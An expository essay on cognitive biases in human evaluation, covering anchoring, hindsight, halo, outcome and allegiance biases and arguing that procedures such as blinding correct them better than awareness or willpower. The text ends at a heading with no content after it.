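# Cognitive biases in evaluation: unconscious influence and the case for correcting it by procedure

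## What cognitive biases are and which ones distort evaluations

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, in a predictable direction, that comes from how people process information. Someone who overestimates distances whenever the air is hazy has a bias, whereas someone whose estimates are sometimes too long and sometimes too short, with no pattern, is only inaccurate. Psychologists have named many biases since the early 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began publishing experiments on intuitive judgement. Korteling, Sassen-van Meer and Toet (2020), in *Neuro-Evolutionary Bias Framework*, put the count above 200, though they add that many of the descriptions overlap and that one bias may be a special case of another.

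Cognitive biases matter most when people judge on behalf of others. Intelligence analysts weigh reports about a foreign government, forensic examiners compare fingerprints, physicians make diagnoses, hiring panels score applicants, and referees decide which papers a journal should print. Most of these evaluators are competent and mean to be fair, but many psychologists, intelligence officers and forensic scientists doubt that this is enough. They think biases are built into human thinking, work outside awareness and persist despite good intentions, so evaluators need set procedures much as pilots need checklists. One rival school holds that people can learn to correct themselves, and another that most so-called biases are sensible shortcuts that experimenters have mistaken for errors. All sides use the term "debiasing" for any attempt to reduce a bias or its effect, whether by changing the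 person or the procedure.

Much of the disagreement about biases comes from how they relate to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explained the relation with an example from eyesight. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it, a rule with some merit because the farther objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But the same rule makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. The heuristic is the rule, and the bias is the pattern of error it produces under certain conditions, so a good heuristic can still produce a real bias.

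Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities in a similar way. People estimate how likely it is that a man is a librarian by how closely he resembles their idea of one (representativeness). Relying on resemblance produces base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common a category is when deciding whether a case belongs to it. People also estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). For example, participants who heard a list of men's and women's names thought it had more names of whichever sex was represented by the more famous people. And people estimate a quantity by starting from some number at hand and adjusting it, usually by too little.

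Kahneman later fitted these findings into a broader account of two kinds of thinking, which his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous. Fast thinking is automatic and nearly effortless. A recruiter who sees a face, for example, gets an impression of warmth without deciding to form one. Slow thinking takes attention and proceeds in steps, as when the recruiter checks whether the dates on a CV add up. In the standard version, a fast answer comes first, and the thinker then accepts it, corrects it or works out another. The final judgement is biased when the fast answer is wrong and the thinker either doesn't check it or checks it with reasoning that is biased in the same direction. Psychologists still argue over whether the two kinds of thinking are separate or lie on a scale, so this account is a simplification. Slow thinking can also produce biased answers, as when a person deliberately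 adjusts an estimate upward from a starting number that is too low, but stops too soon.

### Bias and noise

Errors without a common direction are called noise, which is unwanted scatter in judgements that should agree. Noise is unusually easy to see in Hawaii's courts because in felony cases they appoint three examiners to report independently on whether the defendant was criminally responsible. Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, describe a study of 150 such reports, three to a defendant. All three examiners reached the same opinion in 23 cases, or 46 per cent. In the other cases, a court that had appointed only one examiner could have received a different answer depending on which one it picked. These figures don't show whether the examiners were also biased, because all of them might lean toward finding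 defendants sane and still agree just as often.

A standard formula from statistics joins the two kinds of error, and Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave it a central place in their book *Noise* (2021):

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error here is a judgement minus the true value. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly their typical distance from that average. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so a single miss of ten points counts as much as a hundred misses of one point. Each error is the bias plus that judge's own deviation, v, so its square is bias² + 2 × bias × v + v². Because the bias is the average error, v averages zero across all the judges and the middle term drops out. The mean squared error is therefore bias² plus the average of v², which is noise².

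Suppose a grant proposal deserves 70 points out of 100, and five referees give it 67, 71, 73, 75 and 79. Their errors are −3, 1, 3, 5 and 9, which average 3, so the bias is 3. The errors deviate from that average by −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6. The squares of these deviations average 16, so the noise is the square root of 16, or 4. The squared errors are 9, 1, 9, 25 and 81, which average 25. This equals the squared bias plus the squared noise, 3² + 4².

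If the funding agency could remove the referees' bias entirely, the mean squared error would fall from 25 to 16. If it left the bias alone and halved the noise, the error would fall further, to 9 + 4 = 13. The agency therefore cannot assume that bias is the bigger problem. It also cannot rely on averaging to fix both, because averaging reduces noise but not a bias the referees share. The mean of the five scores is 73, still three points too high.

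### What an experiment on bias can show

In the grant example, somebody knew that the proposal deserved 70 points. Real evaluators seldom know the correct answer, and neither do the people who study them. Experimenters can still detect bias by comparing groups. They randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same material, except for one detail that should make no difference, such as a stray number or the client's identity. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, that detail has influenced them, and at least one group must be wrong on average. The comparison cannot show which group is wrong, or whether both are.

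Researchers express the gap as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The g version includes a small correction for small samples. By a convention in psychology that goes back to the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.8 means that the average member of the higher group scores above 79 per cent of the lower group. But a person drawn at random from the lower group will still outscore a person drawn at random from the higher group about 29 times in 100.

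In most of these experiments, each participant answers under only one condition, so nobody knows what that participant would have answered under the other. A shift in the average could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. Researchers have tried to find out who moves, chiefly by studying anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, pooled 41 studies with 9,825 participants, each of whom had answered at least two anchoring questions. If some people were reliably more suggestible than others, a person who stayed close to the anchor on one question would tend to do so on the next. The average correlation between questions was .126, which is close to zero. By the usual formula for test reliability, a test would need about 28 such questions to reach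 .8, the level psychologists like to see.

Low correlations do not prove that everyone is equally susceptible, because the questions may measure susceptibility poorly. Röseler and colleagues mention one recent report of a reliable measure for a different bias, confirmation bias. For most biases, however, the evidence supports statements about groups rather than individuals. A judge who reads that experts in an experiment favoured the side that hired them learns something about experts in general but little about the expert who is testifying.

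### What "unconscious" and "hard-wired" can mean

People who argue for strict procedures often call biases unconscious and hard-wired. Both words cover several claims, and the claims call for different evidence.

"Unconscious" can mean three things. People may be unaware of the influence, as when an interviewer has no idea that an applicant's accent lowered the score. They may be unaware of the mechanism, as when the interviewer knows that accents sway her but cannot tell how. A hidden mechanism is weak evidence of a problem, because hardly anyone can observe how the mind forms an impression, whether accurate or biased. People recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to observe the steps involved. Finally, people may be unable to stop the influence, as when the interviewer knows about it and tries to discount it, but still marks the applicant down.

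Korteling and colleagues, like many in the field, do not separate being unaware of a bias from being unable to stop it. They describe the processes behind biased judgements as "largely implicit and unconscious", but also write that people feel sure of their judgements even when they know that biases are at work. People in the second case are mostly aware of what is influencing them. The distinction affects which remedy could work. Telling evaluators about an influence can help if they are only unaware of it, but if they cannot stop it, telling them achieves nothing and somebody has to change the conditions under which they judge.

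Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which participants read descriptions of single lessons by student teachers. Some rated the quality of the lesson on a percentile scale, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. One lesson is weak evidence of how good a teacher will become, so the predictions should have been much closer to the middle of the scale than the ratings. The two sets of numbers were identical. Tversky and Kahneman remark that the participants were "undoubtedly aware" of how little one lesson reveals. If so, people can have relevant knowledge and not use it. This is easily confused with the claim that they would fail even if they tried to use it, which the experiment did not test.

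"Hard-wired" is also ambiguous. It can describe a tendency that is innate or one learned so thoroughly that it runs automatically. Literate adults, for example, cannot look at a word in their own language without reading it, though they had to learn to read. Korteling and colleagues trace some biases to how any neural network forms associations and others to tendencies that helped human ancestors survive. Both origins sound innate, but their examples of association include stereotypes and brand preferences, which people acquire from experience. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, likewise suggest that people may learn to judge decisions by their results from seeing others punished when a reasonable choice turns out badly.

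*Does anchoring vary across cultures?* (2023) analysed four anchoring tasks with 6,344 participants in ten countries and found that the strength of the effect differed a good deal between cultures. This is evidence against the idea that everyone is born with the same fixed amount of bias. Anchoring could still have a biological basis, because an innate tendency can vary with upbringing, as height varies with diet.

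### Where biases enter an evaluation

Seven of the 200 or more listed biases are obviously relevant to an evaluator's work, and each tends to arise at a particular stage.

| Stage | Bias | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reading evidence | Confirmation bias | Seeks out, believes and remembers what fits an existing view more readily than what does not |
| Making a numerical estimate | Anchoring | Stays too close to a number considered beforehand |
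| Scoring separate qualities | Halo effect | Lets a general impression, or one striking quality, colour the scores for the others |
| Combining items in sequence | Order effects | Reaches a different verdict when the same items come in a different order |
| Reviewing a past decision | Outcome bias | Rates the decision by how it turned out, even with full knowledge of what the decision-maker knew |
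| Stating how sure one is | Overconfidence | Claims more certainty than the accuracy of the answers justifies |
| The whole assignment | Allegiance | Leans toward the side that hired or pays |

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic experiment on confirmation bias in evaluators in 1979. They recruited 48 students, half supporters and half opponents of the death penalty, and gave each two research summaries, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. The experimenters had invented both studies and swapped the methods between them, so that a design which supported deterrence for some readers undermined it for others. Each camp found the study on its own side better conducted and more convincing. Participants also reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

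Later researchers have often failed to find that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but the other half of that result, the lopsided grading of evidence, is much better supported. A 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on political partisans with more than 18,000 participants. It found an average correlation of about .25 between a person's side and their verdict on otherwise identical information, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.5. Expectation can also distort what people see in data. Tversky and Kahneman describe work by Loren and Jean Chapman, who showed untrained judges a set of invented psychiatric patients, each with a diagnosis and a drawing of a person. The judges reported that suspicious patients had often drawn peculiar eyes, a common belief among clinicians, and they kept reporting this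 even when the Chapmans had arranged the data so that the opposite was true.

Anchoring has the best-known demonstration of any cognitive bias. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who had seen it stop at 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

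Few findings in psychology have more support than anchoring. A recent meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes and reports an average g of 0.825, which remains large after corrections for publication bias. However, the analysis suggests that random numbers have a smaller effect or none. A preprint of that work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people, with the analysis plan filed in advance, in which the strength of the effect also depended on the kind of anchor. A LessWrong review of replications, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, describes a similar difference. Anchoring worked well in a large international replication where experimenters asked participants whether a quantity, such as the population of Chicago, was above or below a certain figure and then asked for an estimate. Two other attempts found no effect when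 experimenters rolled dice in plain view and then asked people to price goods. The most famous anchoring experiment used random numbers, the kind of anchor with the weakest support. This is only a modest comfort for evaluators, because the numbers they see (a previous grade, a prosecutor's demand, a colleague's score) are rarely random and look relevant.

According to the same forum post, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was smaller in the replication than in the original for every question, yet the published effect size was larger. The answers may have been less spread out in the replication, or the two teams may have calculated the statistic differently. The effect size d is the ratio of the gap to the spread of the answers, so a reader who wants to know how far a bias moves a grade or a judge's sentence also needs the raw figures.

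The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its name. His 1920 paper, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, examined the scores army officers had given to men under their command. The officers had orders to rate physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but their scores for these qualities were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought possible. For one set of three raters, physique correlated .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even", and concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

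Thorndike's ratings don't prove a halo effect, because he had no independent measure of the men and so could not say how strongly the qualities really went together. A correlation among ratings always mixes any real link between the qualities with the halo effect. Experimenters can separate the two by holding the person constant, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson did in 1977 by having one lecturer act warmly for some students and coldly for others. The best-replicated form of the effect involves physical attractiveness. Carlota Batres and Victor Shiramizu (2022) analysed ratings of faces by more than 11,000 people in 45 countries and found that raters almost everywhere judged attractive people to have more desirable characters. These data have the same weakness as Thorndike's, since they are also correlations between ratings, but a photograph of an attractive stranger is less likely to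 contain much evidence about honesty.

Order effects appear even in simple arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and its median estimate was 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order, and its median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there. Someone who starts with 8 × 7 × 6 has reached 336 after two steps, while someone who starts with 1 × 2 × 3 has reached 6. The time limit left them little choice but to estimate this way, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much order would affect a referee with hours to spend.

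Solomon Asch had found something similar with descriptions of people in 1946. A man described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious made a better impression than one described with the same words in reverse order. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed the literature in 1992 and found that the direction of order effects depends on the task, so the evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence for any general rule about who benefits from going first. When people hear a short series of simple items and judge once at the end, the early items often carry more weight, but when they revise their opinion after every item, the late ones do.

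Outcome bias affects how people judge a decision once they know its result. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of those who have it. Participants rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 of a point higher when the outcome was a success.

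The design rules out two innocent explanations. If a judge does not know what the physician knew, a death is some evidence that the risks were higher than they looked, and marking the physician down is reasonable. Here the judges had all the information that the physician had. They were also told the odds, 8 per cent, so their ratings cannot be explained by hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how probable it looked beforehand. Of the 140 matched pairs of ratings, 44.3 per cent favoured the success, 9.3 per cent favoured the failure, and 46.4 per cent were equal. Since every participant saw both versions, some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

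Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect was larger, with a d of 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to replicate the original study. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a related finding that lucky or unlucky results change how ethical a decision seems.

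Aiyer and colleagues also asked their participants whether one should take the outcome into account. Only 44 people answered that one should not, and even they rated the decision higher when the patient survived (d = 0.64). This does not establish that they knew the rule and could not follow it, because the group is small and its members stated the rule only after rating the decision, so nobody knows whether they had it in mind at the time. More than nine in ten participants did not reject the use of outcomes, and the average answer was well toward "definitely yes". Most of the people who showed outcome bias were therefore applying a standard that they endorsed. Baron and Hershey would say that the standard is wrong, and for a case with known odds they are right. Evaluators with a mistaken standard need an argument for changing it, while those who hold a good standard but fail to follow it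 need a different remedy.

People often show overconfidence when they state how sure they are. Tversky and Kahneman summarise several studies in which participants estimated many unknown quantities, giving for each a range that they were 98 per cent certain contained the true value. If they had judged their knowledge correctly, 2 per cent of the true values would have fallen outside the ranges. In most studies about 30 per cent did, and people with sophisticated knowledge erred in the same way as novices.

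How much overconfidence an investigator finds depends on how the question is asked. In a further experiment, one group considered 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each named a value that they thought the truth had only a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond. The truth lay beyond it 24 per cent of the time. A second group was given the first group's typical values and estimated the chance that the truth lay beyond each one. Their estimates averaged 34 per cent, but the truth lay beyond the values 26 per cent of the time, so this group was not confident enough. Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that the word "overconfidence" covers separate errors. People overrate their own performance on hard tasks and underrate it on easy ones, but they set ranges that are too narrow far more consistently, and this is the error that should concern readers of forecasts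 and forensic reports.

Allegiance differs from the other six in that money and loyalty contribute to it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* quotes a definition in which working for one party in a lawsuit may shape an expert's thoughts, feelings and behaviour in that party's favour. Deliberately slanting testimony is a separate matter and a breach of professional ethics. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, name three things that might lead an honest expert to favour the client: a sense of belonging to the team, an unnoticed preference for evidence that suits the client, and the wish to be hired again. Only the second is a cognitive bias in the strict sense.

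Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this with 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts received two days of free training on two standard instruments for assessing sex offenders, then returned some weeks later for what they thought was a real consultation, for a $400 fee. Some believed they were working for the defence and others for a prosecution unit, but all scored the same four files. Those on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores than those on the defence side, with effect sizes up to 0.85. The gap was wider on the instrument that leaves more to the scorer's discretion.

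The experts did not choose their side, so the difference cannot come from prosecutors hiring harsher people. It could come from things other than the fee, since each expert also met an attorney who made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at future work. This is again a difference between groups, and in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Daniel Murrie stressed that not every expert in the study scored with a bias.

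Records from real cases agree with the experiment. Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*, cite earlier work in which experts for the state gave the same offenders higher scores on a checklist of psychopathic traits than experts for the defence did (d above 0.83). In real cases, however, each side chooses its experts, and experts can choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, and as a group they opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for either side. None would work only for the prosecution. Some of the gap in the courtroom therefore exists before the experts are hired.

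Attempts to produce allegiance in the laboratory have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert report that one team produced it by sending mock experts partisan letters of engagement, but another team using the same letters did not. In their own study, 159 people with training in legal psychology assessed a child's allegation of sexual abuse for the defence, the victim's counsel or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the allegation (p = .060), but they did differ in which evidence they called most important (p = .047). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the client had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below .05 as significant. These two values are so close to that threshold, and to each other, that they hardly justify opposite conclusions. The incentive to favour the client was also weak. The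 participants, over half of them students, worked online for a voucher worth five or seven euros, without meeting an attorney or having any prospect of another case.

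## The case for relying on procedure

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, thought that the mind distorts evaluations even when the evaluator has no motive, such as pay, to favour one side. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects essays on reasoning that he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, putting laboratory findings into terms they could use. He expected psychologists to complain that he had oversimplified, and on a few points they could, but the book is still one of the clearest statements of the view that good intentions are not enough to prevent bias.

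Heuer compared cognitive biases to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Heuer wrote that a bias likewise "remains compelling even when one is fully aware of its nature", so awareness alone does not make anyone more accurate.

Heuer applied this to the way people judge past intelligence work. Analysts who look back on their forecasts remember them as better than they were. Officials who read a report feel that they already knew most of it. Investigators who examine a failure conclude that the analysts should have seen it coming. All three groups have to recall what they thought before they learned something, and he thought new knowledge rearranges old knowledge too quickly for anyone to notice or reverse. Analysts tended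 to blame unfair reviews on ignorance or self-interest, but Heuer replied that students with nothing at stake make the same mistakes. He accepted that self-interest could also play a part, and he expected professionals to be more biased than students because their careers depend on a reputation for accuracy.

Heuer had little direct evidence about intelligence officers. He found several analysts who had earlier made numerical forecasts and asked them to recall the numbers. By his own account, the results were not clear-cut, though they tended to match what he expected. His case therefore depends mostly on experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff.

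### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders had learned to fight on the plains and suffered several minor defeats. The passage left out the ending and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

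One group of 20 students read only this. Four more groups of 20 read the same passage with a final sentence stating how the war had ended, but each group read a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the information in the passage. Students who had not been told an outcome gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3 and 38.4 per cent.

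Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more probable than students who had not. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, so the British victory, at 23.4, is the paper's most dramatic example and not a typical one. Knowing an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Heuer also wrote that the perceived probability itself roughly doubles, but each uninformed group spread 100 per cent over four outcomes, so its average was 25 per cent, and a typical rise brought that to about 36.

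The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a group of Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An investigator who knows that an attack took place will probably read the files in the same way, and find warnings in reports that looked unimportant when they arrived.

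Fischhoff acknowledged that these results do not prove that anyone made an error. Nobody knows the true probability of a war that happened once, and a reader who learns that the Gurkhas won may have learned something real about fighting in mountains. In his second experiment, Fischhoff gave eighty other students the passages with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The correct answer, at least on average, was the estimate given by students who really did not know. The informed students overshot it by 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

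The Gurkha war illustrates this second result poorly. Students who tried to ignore a British victory rated it 29.8 per cent likely, almost the same as the 29.4 per cent from students who had not read of one. For two of the other three endings, students who tried to ignore the outcome rated it slightly less likely than the uninformed group did. The average of 9.2 points comes mainly from the other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases of psychotherapy. Fischhoff attributed the difference to chance, which is plausible with fewer than 21 students in a group.

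Later replications have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication of the second experiment, with 890 people and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025, in studies that also looked at depressive symptoms. But the evidence for the bias is not limited to these passages. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reviews studies that found it in a wide range of laboratory and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases.

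Fischhoff concluded from the second experiment that people either do not notice how knowing the outcome has changed their thinking or notice and cannot undo it. The next step was to tell people about this effect. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used two-answer general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese (Chinese, in the original tale). On a set of 27 questions, people who had not seen the answers gave the correct one an average probability of 52.6 per cent. Another 109 paid volunteers saw the correct answers circled and had to respond as if they had not.

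| Instructions to the volunteers | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None beyond the basic task | 62.2% |
| A request to pay as much attention as possible | 61.8% |
| A briefing on the bias and how to avoid it | 63.1% |

The briefing described the bias, explained why it occurs, advised the volunteers to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right, and warned them not to overcorrect. It also included an example in which people who knew the answer gave it 60 per cent and people who did not gave it 50. That ten-point difference was almost exactly the average size of the bias, so the volunteers could have made their average nearly perfect by answering as usual and then subtracting ten points each time.

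The experiment has weaknesses, since the volunteers chose their group by picking a convenient time and the figure for uninformed people came from an earlier experiment. Heuer reports the failed briefing alongside the Gurkha results, but Fischhoff never briefed the people who read about the Gurkhas. Even so, the finding has held up well enough for Fischhoff to write in his 2025 review that warnings have "no discernible effect" on hindsight bias.

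Heuer did suggest one remedy, which was for investigators to ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information, and for officials to ask whether they would have believed a report with the opposite conclusion. Fischhoff had recommended a similar question in 1976 but admitted that he had no evidence that it worked. In his 2025 review he is only a little more hopeful, writing that helping people to reconstruct their past perspectives "might help".

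### What it takes to correct a judgement

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke offered an explanation for such failures. They used the term "mental contamination" for an unwanted judgement caused by unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) illustrates it with Ms Green, a partner in a law firm who interviews a young black lawyer. She finds him arrogant and not very brilliant, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race affected her opinion, but she has no access to how her mind produced it.

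Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, summarise the four conditions that Wilson and Brekke thought a person must meet to correct such a judgement. Ms Green must be aware that something unwanted is influencing her, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and spare mental energy to adjust her response. If she fails to meet any of these conditions, her judgement stays wrong. Even if each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time.

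A warning mostly helps with awareness, and perhaps with motivation, so its effect should depend on whether the person meets the other conditions. The studies available in 1994 fit this prediction. Wilson and Brekke, quoted by Econlib (2010), describe contradictory results, in which warnings removed the contamination in some experiments and led people to adjust too little in others. This fit is weaker support than it seems, because a model with four conditions can explain almost any result after the fact, since any failed warning can be put down to a missing condition.

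Knowing the size of a bias is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. Suppose Ms Green scores applicants out of 100, and her scores for black applicants are on average 6 points too low. She suspects this and decides to compensate, but she can't find out how large the bias is because she never interviews the same person with a different skin colour. If she adds 10 points to black applicants' scores, they will be on average 4 points too high, which is closer to the truth than before. If she adds 15, they will be 9 points too high, which is worse than no correction. In general, a correction in the right direction reduces the average error as long as it is smaller than twice the bias.

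Biases are seldom so uniform. Suppose Ms Green marks half of the black applicants down by 12 points and scores the other half correctly. Her average bias is still 6 points. This time she guesses it exactly and adds 6 points to every black applicant's score. Half of these scores are now 6 points too low and the other half 6 points too high. The mean squared error has fallen from 72 to 36, and the average bias is zero. But every score is now wrong, including those she first got right. To do better, she would have to know which applicants she had marked down, and then she would have little need for a general correction.

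A procedure can avoid these difficulties. If the firm also judges a writing sample, it can have someone remove the names and any other clues to race before Ms Green reads it. This is blinding, which means withholding information that an evaluator does not need and that could sway the judgement. Ms Green does not have to notice her bias, know its size or have energy left to fight it. Somebody at the firm still has to want the procedure, but can decide on it once, calmly and in advance. The firm can also act on evidence about groups, which is of little use to Ms Green for checking her opinion of Mr Jones, the lawyer she interviewed.

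### Dror's fallacies

Many competent evaluators take the suggestion that they need such procedures as an insult. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies forensic examiners, traces this reaction to mistaken beliefs about what bias is. He listed these fallacies in 2020 and discusses most of them again in *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025). He argues that people's expectations and past experience always guide what they attend to and how they interpret it. In his view, people need this to think efficiently, but it also gives rise to biases.

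One fallacy is that bias is a matter of character or competence. Laboratory managers who believe this will look for dishonest or careless examiners and leave everyone else's working conditions alone. Dror accepts that some experts slant their findings on purpose, but he considers unintended bias the larger problem because it is more common and harder to detect. Another fallacy is that experience gives immunity. Experts have seen more cases than novices and so have more expectations, which Dror says can make bias worse. A third is that technology removes bias, but programmers can build their biases into it, as researchers have found with face recognition. A fourth, which Dror calls the illusion of control, is that people can get rid of a bias by willpower.

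Dror's strongest versions of these points go further than the evidence described so far. He writes that trying to suppress a bias can increase it, as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind. Fischhoff's briefed volunteers did no better than the others, but they were not clearly worse. Experts make the same errors as novices, which shows that expertise does not protect them, but not that it harms them. An institution deciding whether to rely on experience and effort needs only the weaker claims that neither protects against bias.

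Dror also explains why adding more reviewers may not help. Suppose that three examiners each miss one error in ten. If they work independently, only one error in a thousand will get past all three. But if the second and third know what the first concluded and tend to agree with it, the figure can approach one in ten. Dror thinks that police, forensic laboratories and courts often influence one another in this way. He calls bias that passes from one stage to the next a "bias cascade" and bias that grows as it goes a "bias snowball". Someone has to control what each reviewer knows and when, because greater conscientiousness would not solve this problem. Linear sequential unmasking does this by requiring forensic examiners to record their findings on the evidence before they see the suspect's sample.

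### A dilemma for teachers

Teachers of critical thinking usually give students a list of biases, with definitions and examples, and hope that they will recognise these errors in their own reasoning. The philosophers Tim Kenyon and Guillaume Beaulac think this hope is mostly mistaken. Facts about biases are easy to teach and remember, but they do little to improve judgement. Considering how things might have turned out differently does improve judgement in experiments, but an experimenter usually prompts and guides the participants. People on their own may not think of doing this, may fail to come up with a plausible alternative, or may choose alternatives that suit them. Some then become more confident because they believe they have checked themselves for bias.

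Kenyon and Beaulac try to avoid the dilemma by broadening debiasing to include anything that reduces the bias in what people finally do, even if it leaves their thinking unchanged. They distinguish four levels of debiasing.

| Level | What reduces the bias | Example from a hiring committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upbringing, habit or long training, so that no biased judgement forms | A member who has always lived in a multicultural neighbourhood shows no racial bias in reading the files |
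| 2 | The evaluator's own second thoughts | A member rates a file too low, wonders whether the applicant's name influenced her, and reconsiders |
| 3 | Something in the surroundings that prompts second thoughts | A red folder with notes from a talk on bias lies on the table and reminds her to reconsider |
| 4 | An arrangement that protects the decision, whatever a member privately thinks | The applications carry no names, or the other members outvote her |

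Most teaching aims at the first two levels, which demand the most of the individual. Kenyon and Beaulac want students to learn how to set up and accept arrangements at the third and fourth. They compare this to treatment for addiction, in which therapists teach gamblers to avoid casinos as well as to resist gambling once inside. They also cite a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, in which evaluators tended to define merit in a way that favoured applicants of the sex they associated with the job. Evaluators did so less if they had committed to criteria before learning about the applicants.

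Arrangements at the fourth level work only under certain conditions. A majority vote protects an applicant from one prejudiced member, but not if most of the committee shares the prejudice, just as averaging five referees' scores leaves their common bias in place. Kenyon and Beaulac admit that there is little direct evidence that courses can teach people to build such arrangements. They argue that adding this teaching to a course can only improve the overall chance of success, unless it has literally no chance of working. This ignores that the time spent on a method that rarely works could go to something better. Their stronger argument is that existing courses already cost a great deal and are unlikely to succeed, and that teachers do learn practices from their colleagues, such as marking students' work anonymously.

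### Can people improve on their own?

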